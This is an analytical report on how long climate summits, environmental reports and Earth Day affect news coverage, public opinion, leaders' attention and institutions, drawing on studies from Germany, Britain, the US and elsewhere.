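Individual votes may be more responsive. Herrnstadt and Muehlegger (2014), cited in Elliott et al.'s study of US senators' votes after natural disasters, found that members of Congress were more likely to support environmental bills when their home states had unusual weather. This is consistent with Rowan, since a few changed votes seldom decide whether a bill passes.

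Research on motives partly supports the objection. In *Politicians and climate change*, Moore, Geese and colleagues (2024) reviewed 141 articles and found many cases in which politicians' behaviour did not match their concern. Senator Blanche Lincoln of Arkansas said she was extremely concerned about global warming but voted against a climate bill because it would raise energy prices in a struggling state. A British MP recalled that, during austerity under David Cameron, anyone who raised climate change in cabinet risked being "laughed out of the room". Other politicians do more than their stated concern would predict. The Irish prime minister Brian Cowen, for example, resisted a carbon tax until the financial crisis left his government short of revenue.

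Support can also be a weak sign of commitment. Democrats in US state legislatures were more likely to back climate policies where Republicans held the majority, which made Democrats' support less likely to have consequences. Protests can push politicians away from environmental measures as well as towards them. The British fuel protests of 2000 led the chancellor, Gordon Brown, to rule out new environmental taxes.

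The review also suggests why single events have so little effect on conviction. Politicians often form their views on climate change before they enter politics, through their work, upbringing or ideology. Arnold Schwarzenegger kept campaigning for climate policy after leaving office as governor of California, when he no longer needed votes. But direct experience can make a difference. Local councillors in Tanzania and Malawi traced their concern to severe weather they had lived through. Most national leaders have much less direct experience of disasters, or of the subjects of summits.

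Other researchers have looked for concern in politicians' voices, on the theory that pitch is harder to control than words. In about 33,000 Bundestag speeches from 2011 to 2020, members spoke with more emotion when they mentioned climate change than when they did not. The difference grew over the decade and did not depend on age or party. This looks like a slow shift among politicians generally, which a study of the weeks around a single flood or strike would miss. But a higher pitch may express anger about climate policy as well as fear of climate change, so right-wing members who spoke with emotion were not necessarily asking for more climate policy.

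## How long does attention last after a climate summit?

German newspapers give climate change extra coverage for about two weeks after a UN climate conference ends, and researchers have found similarly short bursts in other countries. Most of this research is about the media and the public, so it provides much weaker evidence about leaders.

UN climate summits are called COPs, short for Conference of the Parties (the countries that have joined the UN climate convention). They have taken place almost every year since 1995, usually for two weeks in November or December, which gives researchers many similar events with known dates. A 2024 study applied a distributed-lag regression to almost nine million articles published in nine German newspapers between 1990 and 2021. In an average week, 1.56% of articles mentioned climate change. In the week a conference opened, the share rose by 0.80 percentage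 points, to about 2.4%.

The researchers could detect extra coverage for five weeks, from the week before the opening week to the third week after it, and it totalled 2.6 points. Only the last two weeks came after the conference ended, and the figures would fit the extra coverage halving every week or two from the closing session. Spread over a year, 2.6 points raises average coverage by only about 3%.

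The table compares conferences with other events, including reports from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science. The last column is explained below.

| Event | Extra coverage in total (percentage points) | Weeks with a detectable effect | Climate attention ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN climate conference | 2.6 | 5 | 1.03 |
| IPCC publication | 1.1 | 2 | 1.31 |
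| Extreme rainfall in Germany | 0.88 | 2 | 0.62 |
| German climate law | 0.53 | 4 | 1.73 |
| Climate protest | 0.49 | 4 | 3.34 |
| G7 or G8 summit | 0.27 | 1 | 0.17 |
| Heatwave in Germany | 0.23 | 1 | 0.18 |

By this measure, a conference is by far the most effective way to get climate change into the newspapers. Its effect was more than ten times that of a heatwave, although heatwaves kill more people in Germany than any other kind of extreme weather.

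### What the extra articles are about

An event can prompt journalists to write about the wider subject, or only about the event. To tell which happened, the researchers calculated a climate attention ratio, the rise in climate coverage in the week of the event divided by the rise in coverage of the event itself. A ratio above one means newspapers also published extra articles on climate change that did not mention the event, while a ratio below one means many articles about the event did not mention climate change.

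The ratio for conferences was 1.03, so nearly all the extra articles were about the conference. This may be one reason coverage fades so soon, since journalists have little more to report once the conference ends. The ratio was somewhat higher for IPCC publications, at 1.31, and by far the highest for protests, at 3.34.

But the ratio for protests is high partly because newspapers wrote so little about the protests themselves. In its first week, a protest raised climate coverage by 0.17 points. Dividing by the ratio, 3.34, gives 0.05 points of coverage of the protest itself, which leaves 0.12 points about climate change more generally. By the same calculation, an IPCC publication added about 0.14 points of general climate coverage, similar to a protest, and a conference added only 0.02. The researchers also counted an article as protest coverage only if it named a campaign group and contained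 both a protest word and a climate word, which probably raised the ratio.

### Why bigger spikes do not prove a higher baseline

Conferences had a much larger effect in the last decade of the study. They raised coverage in the opening week by 0.56 points in 1992–2001, 0.51 points in 2002–2011 and 1.4 points in 2012–2021. The researchers suggest that journalists had become more aware of climate change and linked it to other events more often. Extreme weather had also become more intense, and protests more popular.

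Editors seem to have become more interested in climate change whatever the occasion. The effect of G7 and G8 summits, where the leaders of rich countries discuss many subjects, also grew, from slightly reducing climate coverage in the first decade to raising it by 0.79 points in the last. The timing does not fit well with the idea that the climate conferences gradually built up this interest themselves, because 17 had taken place by the end of 2011 and their effect had not grown.

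Even if conferences caused the larger spikes, coverage could have returned to its previous level after each one. The regression cannot show whether it did, because it gives every year its own average. If a December conference permanently raised coverage, the rise would count as part of the next year's average, not as an effect of the conference. The researchers sensibly used yearly averages to keep the general growth in awareness from distorting their estimates, but as a result they measured the temporary part of the decay model (S) and not the lasting part (L).

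A lasting effect that is hard to notice in any one year could still matter after many conferences. If each conference had permanently added 0.05 points, the 26 conferences up to 2021 would have added 1.3 points in total, nearly as much as the average level of coverage over the whole period.

### Did coverage stay higher after Paris?

Wozniak, Wessler and colleagues (2021), in *The Event-Centered Nature of Global Public Spheres*, looked for a lasting change more directly. They collected 19,593 articles on climate change published from July 2012 to December 2019 in eight newspapers, two each in Germany, India, South Africa and the United States. The Paris conference of 2015 fell near the middle of this period. In all four countries, coverage rose during conferences and then quickly returned to its earlier pattern. The two German newspapers together averaged about nine articles a week and published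 roughly 13 more a week during a conference.

The researchers then compared all the weeks from Paris onwards with the weeks before. Coverage was higher by about 11 articles a week in India and by two or three in the United States, but not detectably higher in Germany or South Africa. They warn against crediting Paris with the increases, because the comparison also includes the effects of everything else that happened in the following four years. American newspapers, for instance, wrote a great deal about climate change in 2017, when the US government announced that it would leave the Paris Agreement.

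That example also suggests how summits could have a delayed effect. The United States could leave the agreement only because the conference had produced one. A summit can bring attention back years later by creating something for governments to join, break or review, and a study of only the first few weeks after a summit would miss this.

Newspaper coverage also concentrated on fewer countries during most conferences, probably because journalists focused on the major powers. Wozniak and colleagues had expected reporters who spent two weeks among delegates from around the world to write about more countries than usual. In India, foreign countries' share of mentions fell.

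Brookings' *Good news about global warming*, written after the 2022 conference, is more optimistic. Brookings researchers examined more than 11 million stories from over 10,000 American news outlets between 2011 and 2022. With one exception, every conference after Paris had a higher peak of coverage than those before it. The researchers argue that this attention may help enforce climate promises, because governments and companies find it harder to delay when the public is watching. But they also found that coverage of the most successful conferences peaked on the first day, before delegates had agreed on anything. That looks more like a response to a well-publicised opening than growing interest in the problem.

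### The conferences of 2025 and 2026

Climate coverage has fallen since Brookings made that case. The University of Colorado's Media and Climate Change Observatory monitors 131 news sources in 59 countries. Its *A Review of Media Coverage of Climate Change and Global Warming* (2025) reports that coverage in 2025 was 14% lower than in 2024 and 38% lower than in 2021, the year of the Glasgow conference.

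The conference in Belém, Brazil, in November 2025 still produced a spike in coverage. Newspaper coverage worldwide rose by 23% from October to November, and by nearly 48% in Latin America, according to the Media and Climate Change Observatory's *Moral failure and deadly negligence* (2025). But November's coverage was 24% lower than a year earlier, when there had also been a conference. October's was 23% lower than a year earlier, according to the Observatory's *A crucial turning point* (2025). These figures imply that coverage also rose by about 25% from October to November 2024. The percentage rise was therefore almost the same in both years, but in 2025 it started from a level nearly a quarter lower, despite thirty years of conferences.

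American broadcast networks now barely cover climate summits, even while they are happening. Media Matters' *Corporate broadcast news covered this year's COP30 global climate summit* reports that ABC, CBS and NBC together gave the summits 18 minutes in 2022, 16 in 2023, 3 in 2024 and 2 in 2025. Cable channels gave the 2025 conference in Belém about three hours, more than in 2024, when the conference opened just after the presidential election. But more than half of all the segments mentioned Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, and Fox News used much of its time to mock him and climate activists. Media Matters is a progressive group that campaigns against conservative media, but its counts of minutes are easy to check. Airtime is still a poor measure of concern, because it counts ridicule the same as alarm.

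The 2026 conference took place in Antalya, Turkey, where delegates failed to agree on a proposed "pact", according to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026). Turktime's *Uluslararası basından COP31'e yoğun ilgi* puts the number of reporters at nearly 4,000, from more than 190 countries. But French radio and television devoted 38% less coverage to the environment during the 2026 conference than during the 2023 one, according to Torrente (2026), in *COP31 : jamais la radio et la télévision n'ont aussi peu parlé d'environnement*. Torrente wrote this for QuotaClimat, which campaigns for more environmental coverage, and compared only the last four conferences, so the "never" ("jamais") in the title applies only to those four.

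### What the public remembers

People may remember a summit, or change their minds because of it, long after coverage stops. Bakaki and Bernauer, in *Do Global Climate Summits Influence Public Awareness and Policy Preferences*, tested this with an experiment during the 2014 conference in Lima, Peru. They surveyed Americans online in late November. In early December, they randomly sent participants two short texts that described the talks as useful, two that described them as failing, or nothing. They surveyed everyone again about ten days later. The final sample had 1,192 people.

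Awareness of climate change rose by about 3 points on a 100-point scale among people who received the texts, compared with those who did not. Whether the texts were positive or negative made no significant difference. Support for climate policies did not change detectably, as measured by questions such as whether people would pay $30 a month more for energy as part of action against global warming.

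Even the small rise in awareness may overstate what people learned about the risk. One of the four awareness questions tested whether people could explain what the conference was, which the texts had partly told them. But people in the control group could follow the real conference in the news, so the experiment may have underestimated the total effect of summit coverage. The second survey came too soon to show whether the effect lasted.

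For *The Appeasement Effect of a UN Climate Summit on the German Public* (2017), Brüggemann, De Silva-Schmidt and colleagues surveyed the same 1,121 people in Germany two weeks before, during and four weeks after the Paris conference. About three-quarters noticed news of the conference at least once a week, but 70% did not discuss it, look for information or comment online that often.

| Share of respondents who | Before | During | Four weeks after |
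|---|---|---|---|
| knew the main aim of the conference | 28% | 36% | 36% |
| knew that global emissions had not fallen | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| considered climate change important | 67% | 67% | 65% |
| thought a global agreement would be effective | 25% | 26% | 30% |
| wanted Germany to play a leading role | 61% | 56% | 56% |
| intended to take political action | 28% | 24% | 27% |

People in Germany learned a little about the conference but nothing measurable about the background, and did not come to see climate change as more important. Their willingness to act politically dipped during the conference and had mostly recovered a month later, but the drop in support for German leadership had not reversed by then. The researchers conclude that the conference had a modest calming effect, because people seemed satisfied that governments had reached a deal. In Downs's cycle, by contrast, enthusiasm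 fades when people discover what a solution would cost.

But the changes are small, and the survey had no comparison group that missed the conference. Germany was also taking in hundreds of thousands of refugees that autumn, which may have made some people less willing to see their country take the lead on any issue.

If a successful summit can reassure people, how journalists judge the outcome may matter as much as how often they mention it. *Success or Failure?* (Oleskog Tryggvason and Shehata, 2024) combined an analysis of news coverage of the Glasgow conference with survey interviews in Sweden, some of them spread over successive days to follow opinion as the news changed. People formed a view of whether the conference had succeeded immediately after it ended, and the news influenced them most when negotiators settled the final agreement. Several weeks later, the study still found small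 effects on people's general beliefs about climate change.

Other researchers found that leading online newspapers in Australia, Britain, India and the United States emphasised the progress made at Glasgow, while prominent users of Facebook and Instagram emphasised its failures. After Antalya, much of the argument was about who to blame, as the title of Carbon Brief's *Media reaction* (2026) suggests. It is hard to predict how calling a summit a failure affects concern, since it could alarm people or persuade them that nothing will work.

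### What can this tell us about leaders?

None of these studies measured how seriously leaders took climate change. Newspaper coverage offers some indirect evidence because, as Brookings notes, leading papers reflect elite opinion well. But these papers have also hired more climate reporters, who produce more stories whether or not elites have become more concerned.

Leaders may also pay attention for longer than press coverage lasts. Their officials prepare for a conference for months and may have to carry out its decisions for years, and little of this work is reported. But if a head of government gives a speech on the opening day and flies home, the leader's own attention could fade even faster than the coverage.

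The Lima experiment is one reason to expect a climate summit to have little direct effect on leaders. The texts raised awareness most among people who started with little, and made no detectable difference to the best informed. Most leaders already know a good deal about climate change, so another conference is unlikely to make them much more aware. They might learn more from a summit on a risk they had barely heard of.

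Summits could also affect leaders indirectly, by making voters demand action. The evidence for this is weak, since the extra coverage lasts only weeks, the Americans in the experiment did not change their policy preferences, and support for German leadership fell after Paris. Politicians also do not always pay more attention to climate change when newspapers do. German newspapers mentioned it more after extreme rainfall, but most European parties did not mention it more in their press releases after deadly weather.

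Researchers could measure leaders' attention more directly by applying the German newspaper study's method to weekly parliamentary questions. They would need to count questions about the conference separately from other questions about climate change. If members of parliament respond as German journalists did, nearly all the extra questions would be about the conference.

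## Which environmental conferences and reports left institutions and laws behind?

Some environmental conferences have left institutions and treaties that lasted for decades, even though news coverage of a climate conference fades within weeks. The clearest cases are the UN conferences in Stockholm (1972) and Rio de Janeiro (1992) and the Paris climate conference (2015). Reports have rarely changed the law on their own. The reports with the clearest legacies reached governments or conference delegates who were already looking for a proposal.

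### Does government reorganise when the public is worried?

Peters and Hogwood tested Downs's cycle on the US federal government. They used an official manual to list every federal body that the government created, replaced or abolished between March 1933 and July 1982. They found 2,071 such changes and sorted them into 15 policy areas and a category for the rest. They used these changes rather than budgets to measure political attention, because a budget can grow just because more people qualify for a benefit. They measured public attention with 79 Gallup polls that asked about the country's most important problem.

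The polls covered 12 of the policy areas. Reorganisation peaked in the same decade as public concern in seven of them, a decade later in four, and before public concern in one, welfare. One of the four, commerce, must be a mistake, because the study's own figures put its reorganisation peak in the 1930s, and the polls began only in 1935, so they couldn't have shown concern peaking a decade earlier. But the pattern still supports Downs's idea that government acts during a burst of concern or soon after it.

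Peters and Hogwood also report that areas with a peak in the middle of the period had on average 66% more activity after the peak decade than before it. This is weaker evidence that attention settles at a higher level, because their last "decade" runs from 1970 to mid-1982, about twelve and a half years. In transportation, for example, there were fewer changes per year after the peak than before it.

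Changes were most concentrated in the environment, which had none before 1960 and 33 afterwards. The 33 changes divide as follows, where the numbers of abolished bodies are the totals minus the other two kinds of change.

| Federal environmental bodies | 1960s | 1970 to mid-1982 |
|---|---|---|
| Created | 9 | 6 |
| Replaced by a new body | 2 | 5 |
| Abolished without replacement | 0 | 11 |

Downs wrote that new institutions almost always persist, so 11 abolitions against 15 creations is surprisingly high. However, the count gives a minor office the same weight as the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which survived, so it does not show that the government was giving up on the environment. It does suggest that researchers should check whether a new body still exists after ten years and, if not, look for a successor.

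The study covers one country, and a decade is far too long a unit to isolate the effect of a two-week conference. What delegates agreed and what governments did next are better evidence.

### What Stockholm created

The UN Conference on the Human Environment met in Stockholm in June 1972. Kaiser and Meyer's *International Organizations and Environmental Protection in the Global Twentieth Century* traces it partly to acid rain. Britain and West Germany had built tall chimneys to clean their own air, and the wind carried the pollution to Scandinavian lakes and forests, so Sweden wanted the subject on the international agenda. Soviet bloc countries stayed away because East Germany was not in the UN, and many developing countries suspected that rich ones wanted them to pay for damage that industrialisation had caused.

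Delegates nevertheless recommended a permanent body, and in December 1972 the UN General Assembly created the UN Environment Programme (UNEP). UNEP is based in Nairobi, and its first head was Maurice Strong, who had run the conference. Few institutions are so directly linked to a staged event. International organisations were already starting to work on the environment, and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, had set up an environment committee in 1970. But without the conference, the UN would have had no obvious reason to found a new body in 1972.

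UNEP cannot make binding rules, and its budget has always been small. Its influence has come from bringing governments and scientists together. It convened the negotiations that led to the ozone treaties of 1985 and 1987, and in 1988 it founded the IPCC with the World Meteorological Organization. Some other body might have done this work without UNEP, but part of what later conferences and reports achieved goes back to Stockholm.

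### *The Limits to Growth* had many readers but left no law

*The Limits to Growth* came out in March 1972, three months before the Stockholm conference. The Club of Rome, an international group of scientists, business people and officials, had commissioned it from a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that included Donella Meadows. The team used a computer model to project population, industrial output, food, resources and pollution under different assumptions. In many runs, growth continued until it overshot what the planet could support, then population and output collapsed.

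Kaiser and Meyer write that the book greatly impressed the Western public and some policymakers, though critics soon caricatured it as an exaggeration. The most powerful politician it persuaded was Sicco Mansholt, who read a draft before publication and became president of the European Commission in spring 1972. In a letter to his predecessor, he proposed that Europe stop treating economic growth as its main goal. In October 1972 Western European heads of government asked for an environmental programme. The European Communities adopted their first in 1973, a second in 1977 and a directive to protect wild birds in 1979, although the treaties gave them no explicit power over the environment.

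The programme did not adopt the book's central idea of limiting growth. The heads of government wanted to reconcile growth with a cleaner environment. They also had reasons to act besides the book, including the Stockholm conference and the risk that different national pollution rules would obstruct trade. Mansholt left office in January 1973, and the oil crisis that autumn turned governments' attention back to unemployment and deficits. The book probably changed many people's thinking about the planet, but it is hard to name a law that would not exist without it.

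One reason may be that the book offered little for a minister to adopt. It made practical suggestions, such as recycling, solar energy and longer-lasting goods, but its main message was that the whole economy had to change. In Kingdon's terms, it described a problem without a solution that officials could use.

### Did the conferences spread environment ministries?

Busch and Jörgens (2005), in *The international sources of policy convergence*, studied 25 industrialised countries and 18 in Central and Eastern Europe. Governments created environment ministries and separate environmental agencies much faster than average in the early 1970s and again in the early 1990s, around the times of the Stockholm and Rio conferences. By 2003, 26 of the 43 countries had a separate agency, and all except the United States had a ministry. In the United States, the EPA does much the same job as a ministry.

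No treaty obliged them to do this. Busch and Jörgens also doubt that each government was simply responding to its own pollution, which had been a problem for decades and did not suddenly worsen in those years. They suggest that preparing for a conference made governments review what they were doing and decide who would represent them. The Stockholm declaration also called on countries to give "appropriate institutions" responsibility for the environment. But Busch and Jörgens accept that the timing alone does not prove their case.

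Kaiser and Meyer's list of new ministries gives further reasons for caution. It includes nine countries that established ministries between 1970 and 1973: Australia, Austria, Britain, Canada, Denmark, East Germany, France, Italy and Norway. Britain, Canada, Denmark and France did so in 1970 or 1971, before the conference. They may have been preparing for it, since the UN had decided in 1968 to hold it, or responding to the same public concern that led to it. East Germany set up a ministry even though it did not attend.

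A second group, including Brazil, Finland, the Netherlands, Sweden, Switzerland and West Germany, established ministries between 1982 and 1988, when there was no comparable UN conference. The end of communist rule is an obvious alternative explanation for the acceleration in the early 1990s. Eleven of the 18 countries in Central and Eastern Europe created an environment ministry within three years of becoming sovereign. New states had to design a whole government anyway, but many included this ministry despite being short of money and staff. Busch and Jörgens see this as a sign that modern states had come to be expected to have one.

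Statistical studies support some kind of international influence. Frank, Hironaka and Schofer examined five measures of environmental activity over the twentieth century, including ministries, national parks and laws requiring environmental impact assessments. They found that the spread of a global norm that states have a basic duty to protect the environment explained all five better than national wealth or environmental damage did. *The Global Spread of Environmental Ministries* (Aklin and Urpelainen, 2014) covered 1960 to 2009 and found that countries had strong incentives to create a ministry when they were becoming democratic while international concern about the environment was high.

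None of this evidence separates the effect of the conferences from that of other influences spreading the idea, such as scientific networks, treaties and campaign groups. In an early version of their paper, Aklin and Urpelainen measured international concern by the yearly flow of environmental aid, according to AidData's *Credible Commitments and Environmental Aid* (2010). Aid could rise without any conference, and it also gives a poor country a financial reason to have a ministry that can receive it. A better test would use the month each government decided to create its ministry and compare governments that prepared for the conference with similar ones that did not.

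Researchers have directly tested whether the conferences affected treaty ratification. They used 255 environmental treaties that opened for signature between 1950 and 2000, and estimated how likely a country was to ratify a given treaty in a given year. After adjusting for wealth, democracy and the number of other countries that had already ratified, they found no detectable change after Stockholm, but the odds were about 23% lower after Rio. Governments may have struggled to keep up with new treaties, since 84 of the 255 date from 1990 to 2000, compared with 66 from the 1980s, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that Rio discouraged ratification. But if either conference made governments more willing to join environmental treaties in general, the effect was too small to detect.

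It is also unclear how much a new ministry achieves. King's College London's *Dedicated climate ministry helps deliver emissions cuts, research finds* reports that annual emissions in countries that set up a climate ministry fell, relative to other countries, by 0.36 tonnes per person after one year and 1.06 tonnes after five. These countries did not adopt significantly more climate policies than others, and the researchers suggest that the ministry helped by giving climate action a focal point. But governments may instead create such ministries when emissions are already about to fall. The drop within a year makes this more plausible, because a new ministry could hardly get many power stations replaced by then.

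### From the Brundtland report to Rio

In 1983 the UN General Assembly called for a commission on environment and development, and Gro Harlem Brundtland, who had briefly been Norway's prime minister, became its chair. Its report, *Our Common Future* (1987), popularised the term "sustainable development", meaning development that meets people's needs now without leaving future generations unable to meet theirs. Unlike *The Limits to Growth*, it presented growth as part of the answer, so rich and poor countries could both support it.

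The commissioners also proposed an international conference to follow up their work. In December 1989 the General Assembly called one for 1992, twenty years after the Stockholm conference. The report therefore has a documented link to the Rio conference, or Earth Summit, which the Council on Foreign Relations' *UN Climate Talks* describes as the largest meeting of world leaders until then.

The treaties that leaders signed in Rio also had other origins. The climate convention, which commits countries to preventing "dangerous" human interference with the climate, followed the IPCC's first assessment in 1990. UNEP had been preparing the biodiversity convention since 1988. Governments would probably have negotiated both treaties even without Brundtland's commission, since concern about the environment was high in the late 1980s after the Chernobyl accident and the discovery of the ozone hole.

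Rio gave the negotiations a deadline. Negotiators finished both texts in May 1992, weeks before leaders arrived to sign them. Some governments also wanted a forest convention, but developing countries with large forests objected, and the conference produced only a non-binding statement of principles on forests. The deadline seems to have helped governments finish agreements they were already close to reaching, but it did not resolve their wider disagreement over forests.

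Rio also left a long action plan, Agenda 21, which recommended that every government adopt a national strategy for sustainable development. Busch and Jörgens found that almost all the national environmental strategies from 1992 to 1997 refer prominently to Agenda 21 or the conference. Opposition parties and campaigners cited it to pressure governments. But the idea was already spreading before Rio. The Dutch had published a plan in 1989 that several countries copied directly, and it also shaped an EU programme that other member states then borrowed from.

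Governments in Central and Eastern Europe responded more to lenders and donors than to a UN recommendation. From 1992 the World Bank required borrowers to prepare an environmental action plan, and Busch and Jörgens attribute the plans of Albania, Moldova, Macedonia and Bosnia-Herzegovina to this condition. By 2003 all 18 countries in the region had an action plan of the kind lenders and donors wanted, but only ten had the sustainable development strategy the UN had recommended.

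### Why Johannesburg left less

The World Summit on Sustainable Development met in Johannesburg in 2002, ten years after Rio. It produced no new convention or major new institution. Leaders adopted a declaration and a plan that set targets such as halving the share of people without basic sanitation by 2015. The EU wanted a target for renewable energy, but the United States and oil-exporting countries opposed it, and the final text had no number or date. Much of the publicity went to voluntary partnerships between governments, companies and charities.

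The Johannesburg summit had as much ceremony as Rio, but governments had no treaty to sign. Officially, it was largely meant to review and carry out their earlier promises. The timing was also poor, because terrorism and the prospect of war in Iraq dominated international politics. President George W. Bush did not attend.

In 1997 the UN asked all members to complete a national strategy for sustainable development by 2002. Busch and Jörgens report that ten OECD countries adopted a strategy or presented a complete draft in 2002 alone. By 2003, 20 of the 25 industrialised countries in their study had one. A summit with few results of its own can therefore still lead governments to complete strategies they have been asked for, though carrying out a strategy is much harder than publishing it.

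### Did the Stern Review produce Britain's Climate Change Act?

The Climate Change Act 2008 made Britain the first country with a legally binding long-term target for cutting its emissions. The Act requires the government to set five-year limits called carbon budgets, and it created an independent committee that advises on them and reports on progress to Parliament. The order of events suggests that the economist Nicholas Stern's review of climate economics for the British government played a smaller role in the Act than people often assume. The review often gets some of the credit because it came out two years before the Act.

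| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| April 2005 | MPs from the three main parties present a climate change bill, which does not become law |
| May 2005 | The campaign group Friends of the Earth launches a national campaign for such a law |
| July 2005 | Gordon Brown, the chancellor, commissions the Stern Review shortly after a G8 summit that discussed climate change |
| September 2006 | David Cameron, the new Conservative leader, calls for a climate change bill |
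| October 2006 | Stern publishes the review |
| November 2006 | The Labour government announces a bill |
| November 2008 | The Act becomes law, after only a handful of MPs vote against it |

Stern estimated that unchecked climate change would eventually do as much harm as losing at least 5% of global output every year, while avoiding the worst of it would cost about 1%. Other economists disputed these figures, largely because Stern gave future generations more weight than is usual. The review did not propose the law, and two weeks would have been very little time to devise one. By that November, 412 of the 646 MPs had already signed a motion calling for a bill.

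Campaigning and party competition explain the timing better. Cameron was using the environment to change his party's image, and Labour did not want to lose the issue to him. The Liberal Democrats were also in favour, so the parties could compete to look more ambitious with little fear of attack from one another. The review was available to every government, yet no other country passed a similar law at that point, so something particular to British politics must have made the difference.

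The review may still help explain why the bill met so little resistance inside the government. Finance ministries often resist environmental measures because of the cost, but this time the Treasury itself had published the argument that delay would cost more. This explanation is difficult to test. The review seems to have helped a proposal that others had already prepared and made popular.

### Paris, the 1.5°C report and net zero

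In 2015, governments made another treaty under the Rio climate convention, the Paris Agreement. Each country decides how much to cut its emissions, and the size of the cut is not legally binding. But countries must submit a new pledge every five years, report on their progress and take part in a collective review. Most missed the February 2025 deadline for the third round of pledges.

Delegates at the conference also asked the IPCC to report on limiting warming to 1.5°C. Small island states had won a reference to this limit, which few scientists had studied in detail. In October 2018, the IPCC reported that to stay within 1.5°C with little or no overshoot, the world would have to cut carbon dioxide emissions by about 45% between 2010 and 2030 and reach net zero around 2050. Net zero means that people remove as much carbon dioxide from the air as they emit.

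The IPCC report attracted some newspaper coverage, as its reports tend to, but its effect on officials is easier to trace in Britain. In April 2018 a minister said the government would ask its climate committee for advice on a tougher target once the IPCC had reported, and the government did so a week after publication. The committee recommended net zero by 2050 in May 2019, and the government wrote that target into law in June.

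Protest is the obvious rival explanation, and it may be why the government accepted the committee's advice within six weeks. School strikes had spread through Britain that spring, and in April Extinction Rebellion had blocked roads in central London for more than a week. Theresa May was also about to leave office as prime minister and wanted a legacy. But the request for advice came before any of this, so protest cannot explain why the committee was working on the question.

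The 2008 Act made that speed possible. Ministers could change the target by order, without a new Act, and the Commons approved the order without a vote. The existing committee turned a scientific report into a recommendation for the UK while public attention was high. This is perhaps the best example of an institution created in one period of concern helping governments act during the next.

The idea of net zero predated the report, however. The Paris Agreement already called for a balance between emissions and removals in the second half of the century, and Sweden had passed a law in 2017 targeting net zero by 2045. The report supplied a widely accepted date. The European Commission proposed climate neutrality by 2050 in November 2018, and the EU made it law in 2021. The British hosts of that year's Glasgow conference estimated that net-zero targets covered about 90% of the world economy,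 up from 30% two years earlier. Many of these targets were not backed by law and were set for dates long after the leaders who announced them would have left office.

### Which legacies have weakened

The United States has withdrawn furthest. In a memorandum of 7 January 2026, President Trump ordered the government to leave a long list of international organizations and treaties (Federal Register, *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties*, 2026). The 66 entries include the climate convention from Rio and the IPCC, according to Columbia Law School's *White House and State Department Announce Withdrawals from International Organizations*. A separate withdrawal from the Paris Agreement took effect on 27 January, and the exit from the climate convention is due in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at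 COP31* (2026).

The United States had left the Paris Agreement once before, in 2020, and President Biden brought it back within months. Leaving the climate convention is more serious because only members of the convention can belong to the agreement. American lawyers disagree about whether a future president could rejoin the convention without a new Senate vote. The United States is also outside the biodiversity convention, because the Senate never approved it.

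More than fifty years after the Stockholm conference, UNEP still measures how far governments' promises fall short. In October 2026 its scientists projected that the world would warm by another 1.2°C even if all countries kept their promises, about 0.1°C more than they had projected a year earlier. They attributed the change at least partly to the American withdrawal, according to Naharnet's *US is a big reason for world losing ground* (2026). UNEP has therefore outlasted some of the commitments it monitors. The yearly conferences have also continued, although the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, judged in *COP31 Ends Chaotically as Rich Nations Torpedo Climate Finance* that the one in Antalya produced few meaningful commitments.

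Other bodies have changed form, as Peters and Hogwood would expect. The UN set up a commission to follow up on the Rio decisions, then replaced it with a new forum in 2013. Britain created a department for energy and climate change in 2008, merged it into the business department in 2016 and set up a similar one in 2023.

In October 2025 the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised to repeal Britain's Climate Change Act, which had outlasted six changes of prime minister. Her promise ended the agreement between parties that had got the Act through Parliament. A future government would still need a majority of MPs to repeal it, whereas Trump began the American withdrawals with a memorandum.

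## Do commemorative days have effects after the day is over?

The first Earth Day, on 22 April 1970, seems to have influenced attitudes in American communities for at least ten years. Researchers have tested few other commemorative days for lasting effects, and they seem not to have tested the UN's days on epidemics and nuclear weapons.

Gaylord Nelson, a US senator from Wisconsin, conceived Earth Day in 1969 to force the environment "into the political dialogue of the country". Between 20 and 25 million people, about one American in ten, took part in the first Earth Day. A small national committee supplied information, but each community chose its own activities, which included marches, lectures, tree planting and litter picking.

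### Rain as a natural experiment

Communities with large Earth Day events may already have cared more about the environment, so comparing them with other places would be weak evidence of the events' effects. *Every Day Is Earth Day* (Hungerman and Moorthy, 2023) uses rain to address this problem. Rain keeps people at home and cuts outdoor events short, but rain on a single day should be unrelated to residents' views.

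For each county, the economists took the rainfall on 22 April 1970 and subtracted the county's average for that date between 1968 and 1990. Much of the country had good weather, but almost every state had some rain. Wet and dry counties did not differ detectably in the 1970 census. The economists then examined three outcomes.

| Outcome | Data | Effect of more rain on Earth Day |
|---|---|---|
| Attitudes | A national survey, 1977–1993, which asked whether the country spent too little, about the right amount or too much on the environment | 4 mm more rain raised opposition to spending by 0.08 standard deviations among people who were under 20 in 1970 |
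| Carbon monoxide in the air | Monitors in roughly 200 to 300 counties, 1970–1988 | 2.5 mm more rain raised the level by 0.115 parts per million, or 0.086 standard deviations |
| Infant health | Almost all US births, 1980–1988 | 10 mm more rain raised the share of babies with a congenital abnormality by 0.3 percentage points, from an average of about 1% |

The effects in the first two rows are for a typical difference in rainfall (one standard deviation) among the places studied. The effect on attitudes is modest, about the same as that of being four years older when answering the survey. The effect on carbon monoxide is about 4% of the fall in its average level over the period.

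The carbon monoxide effect was also slow to appear. Hungerman and Moorthy could not distinguish it from zero until 1975, when it was about 8% of the average level. It then shrank gradually in the late 1970s. A study limited to the first two years, like Birkland's, would have missed it.

### Why the effect was strongest among schoolchildren

The effect on attitudes came almost entirely from people who were of school age in 1970. When the economists added older people to the sample one year of age at a time, the estimate started to decline at around age 15.

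One reason is that Earth Day was largely a school event. The organisers chose a date between the spring holidays and the end of the school year, and about 10,000 high schools and 2,000 colleges took part. In reports from the time, about four in five high school and college students said their school had held an event. Children may also have had less settled opinions than their parents.

But the method is worse at detecting effects on adults. Many adults followed Earth Day on television, which they could do whatever the weather. If the broadcasts changed their minds, the effect would have been similar in rainy and dry counties, and the comparison would not detect it. The age pattern therefore does not prove that Earth Day had no effect on adults.

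### Weak points of the study

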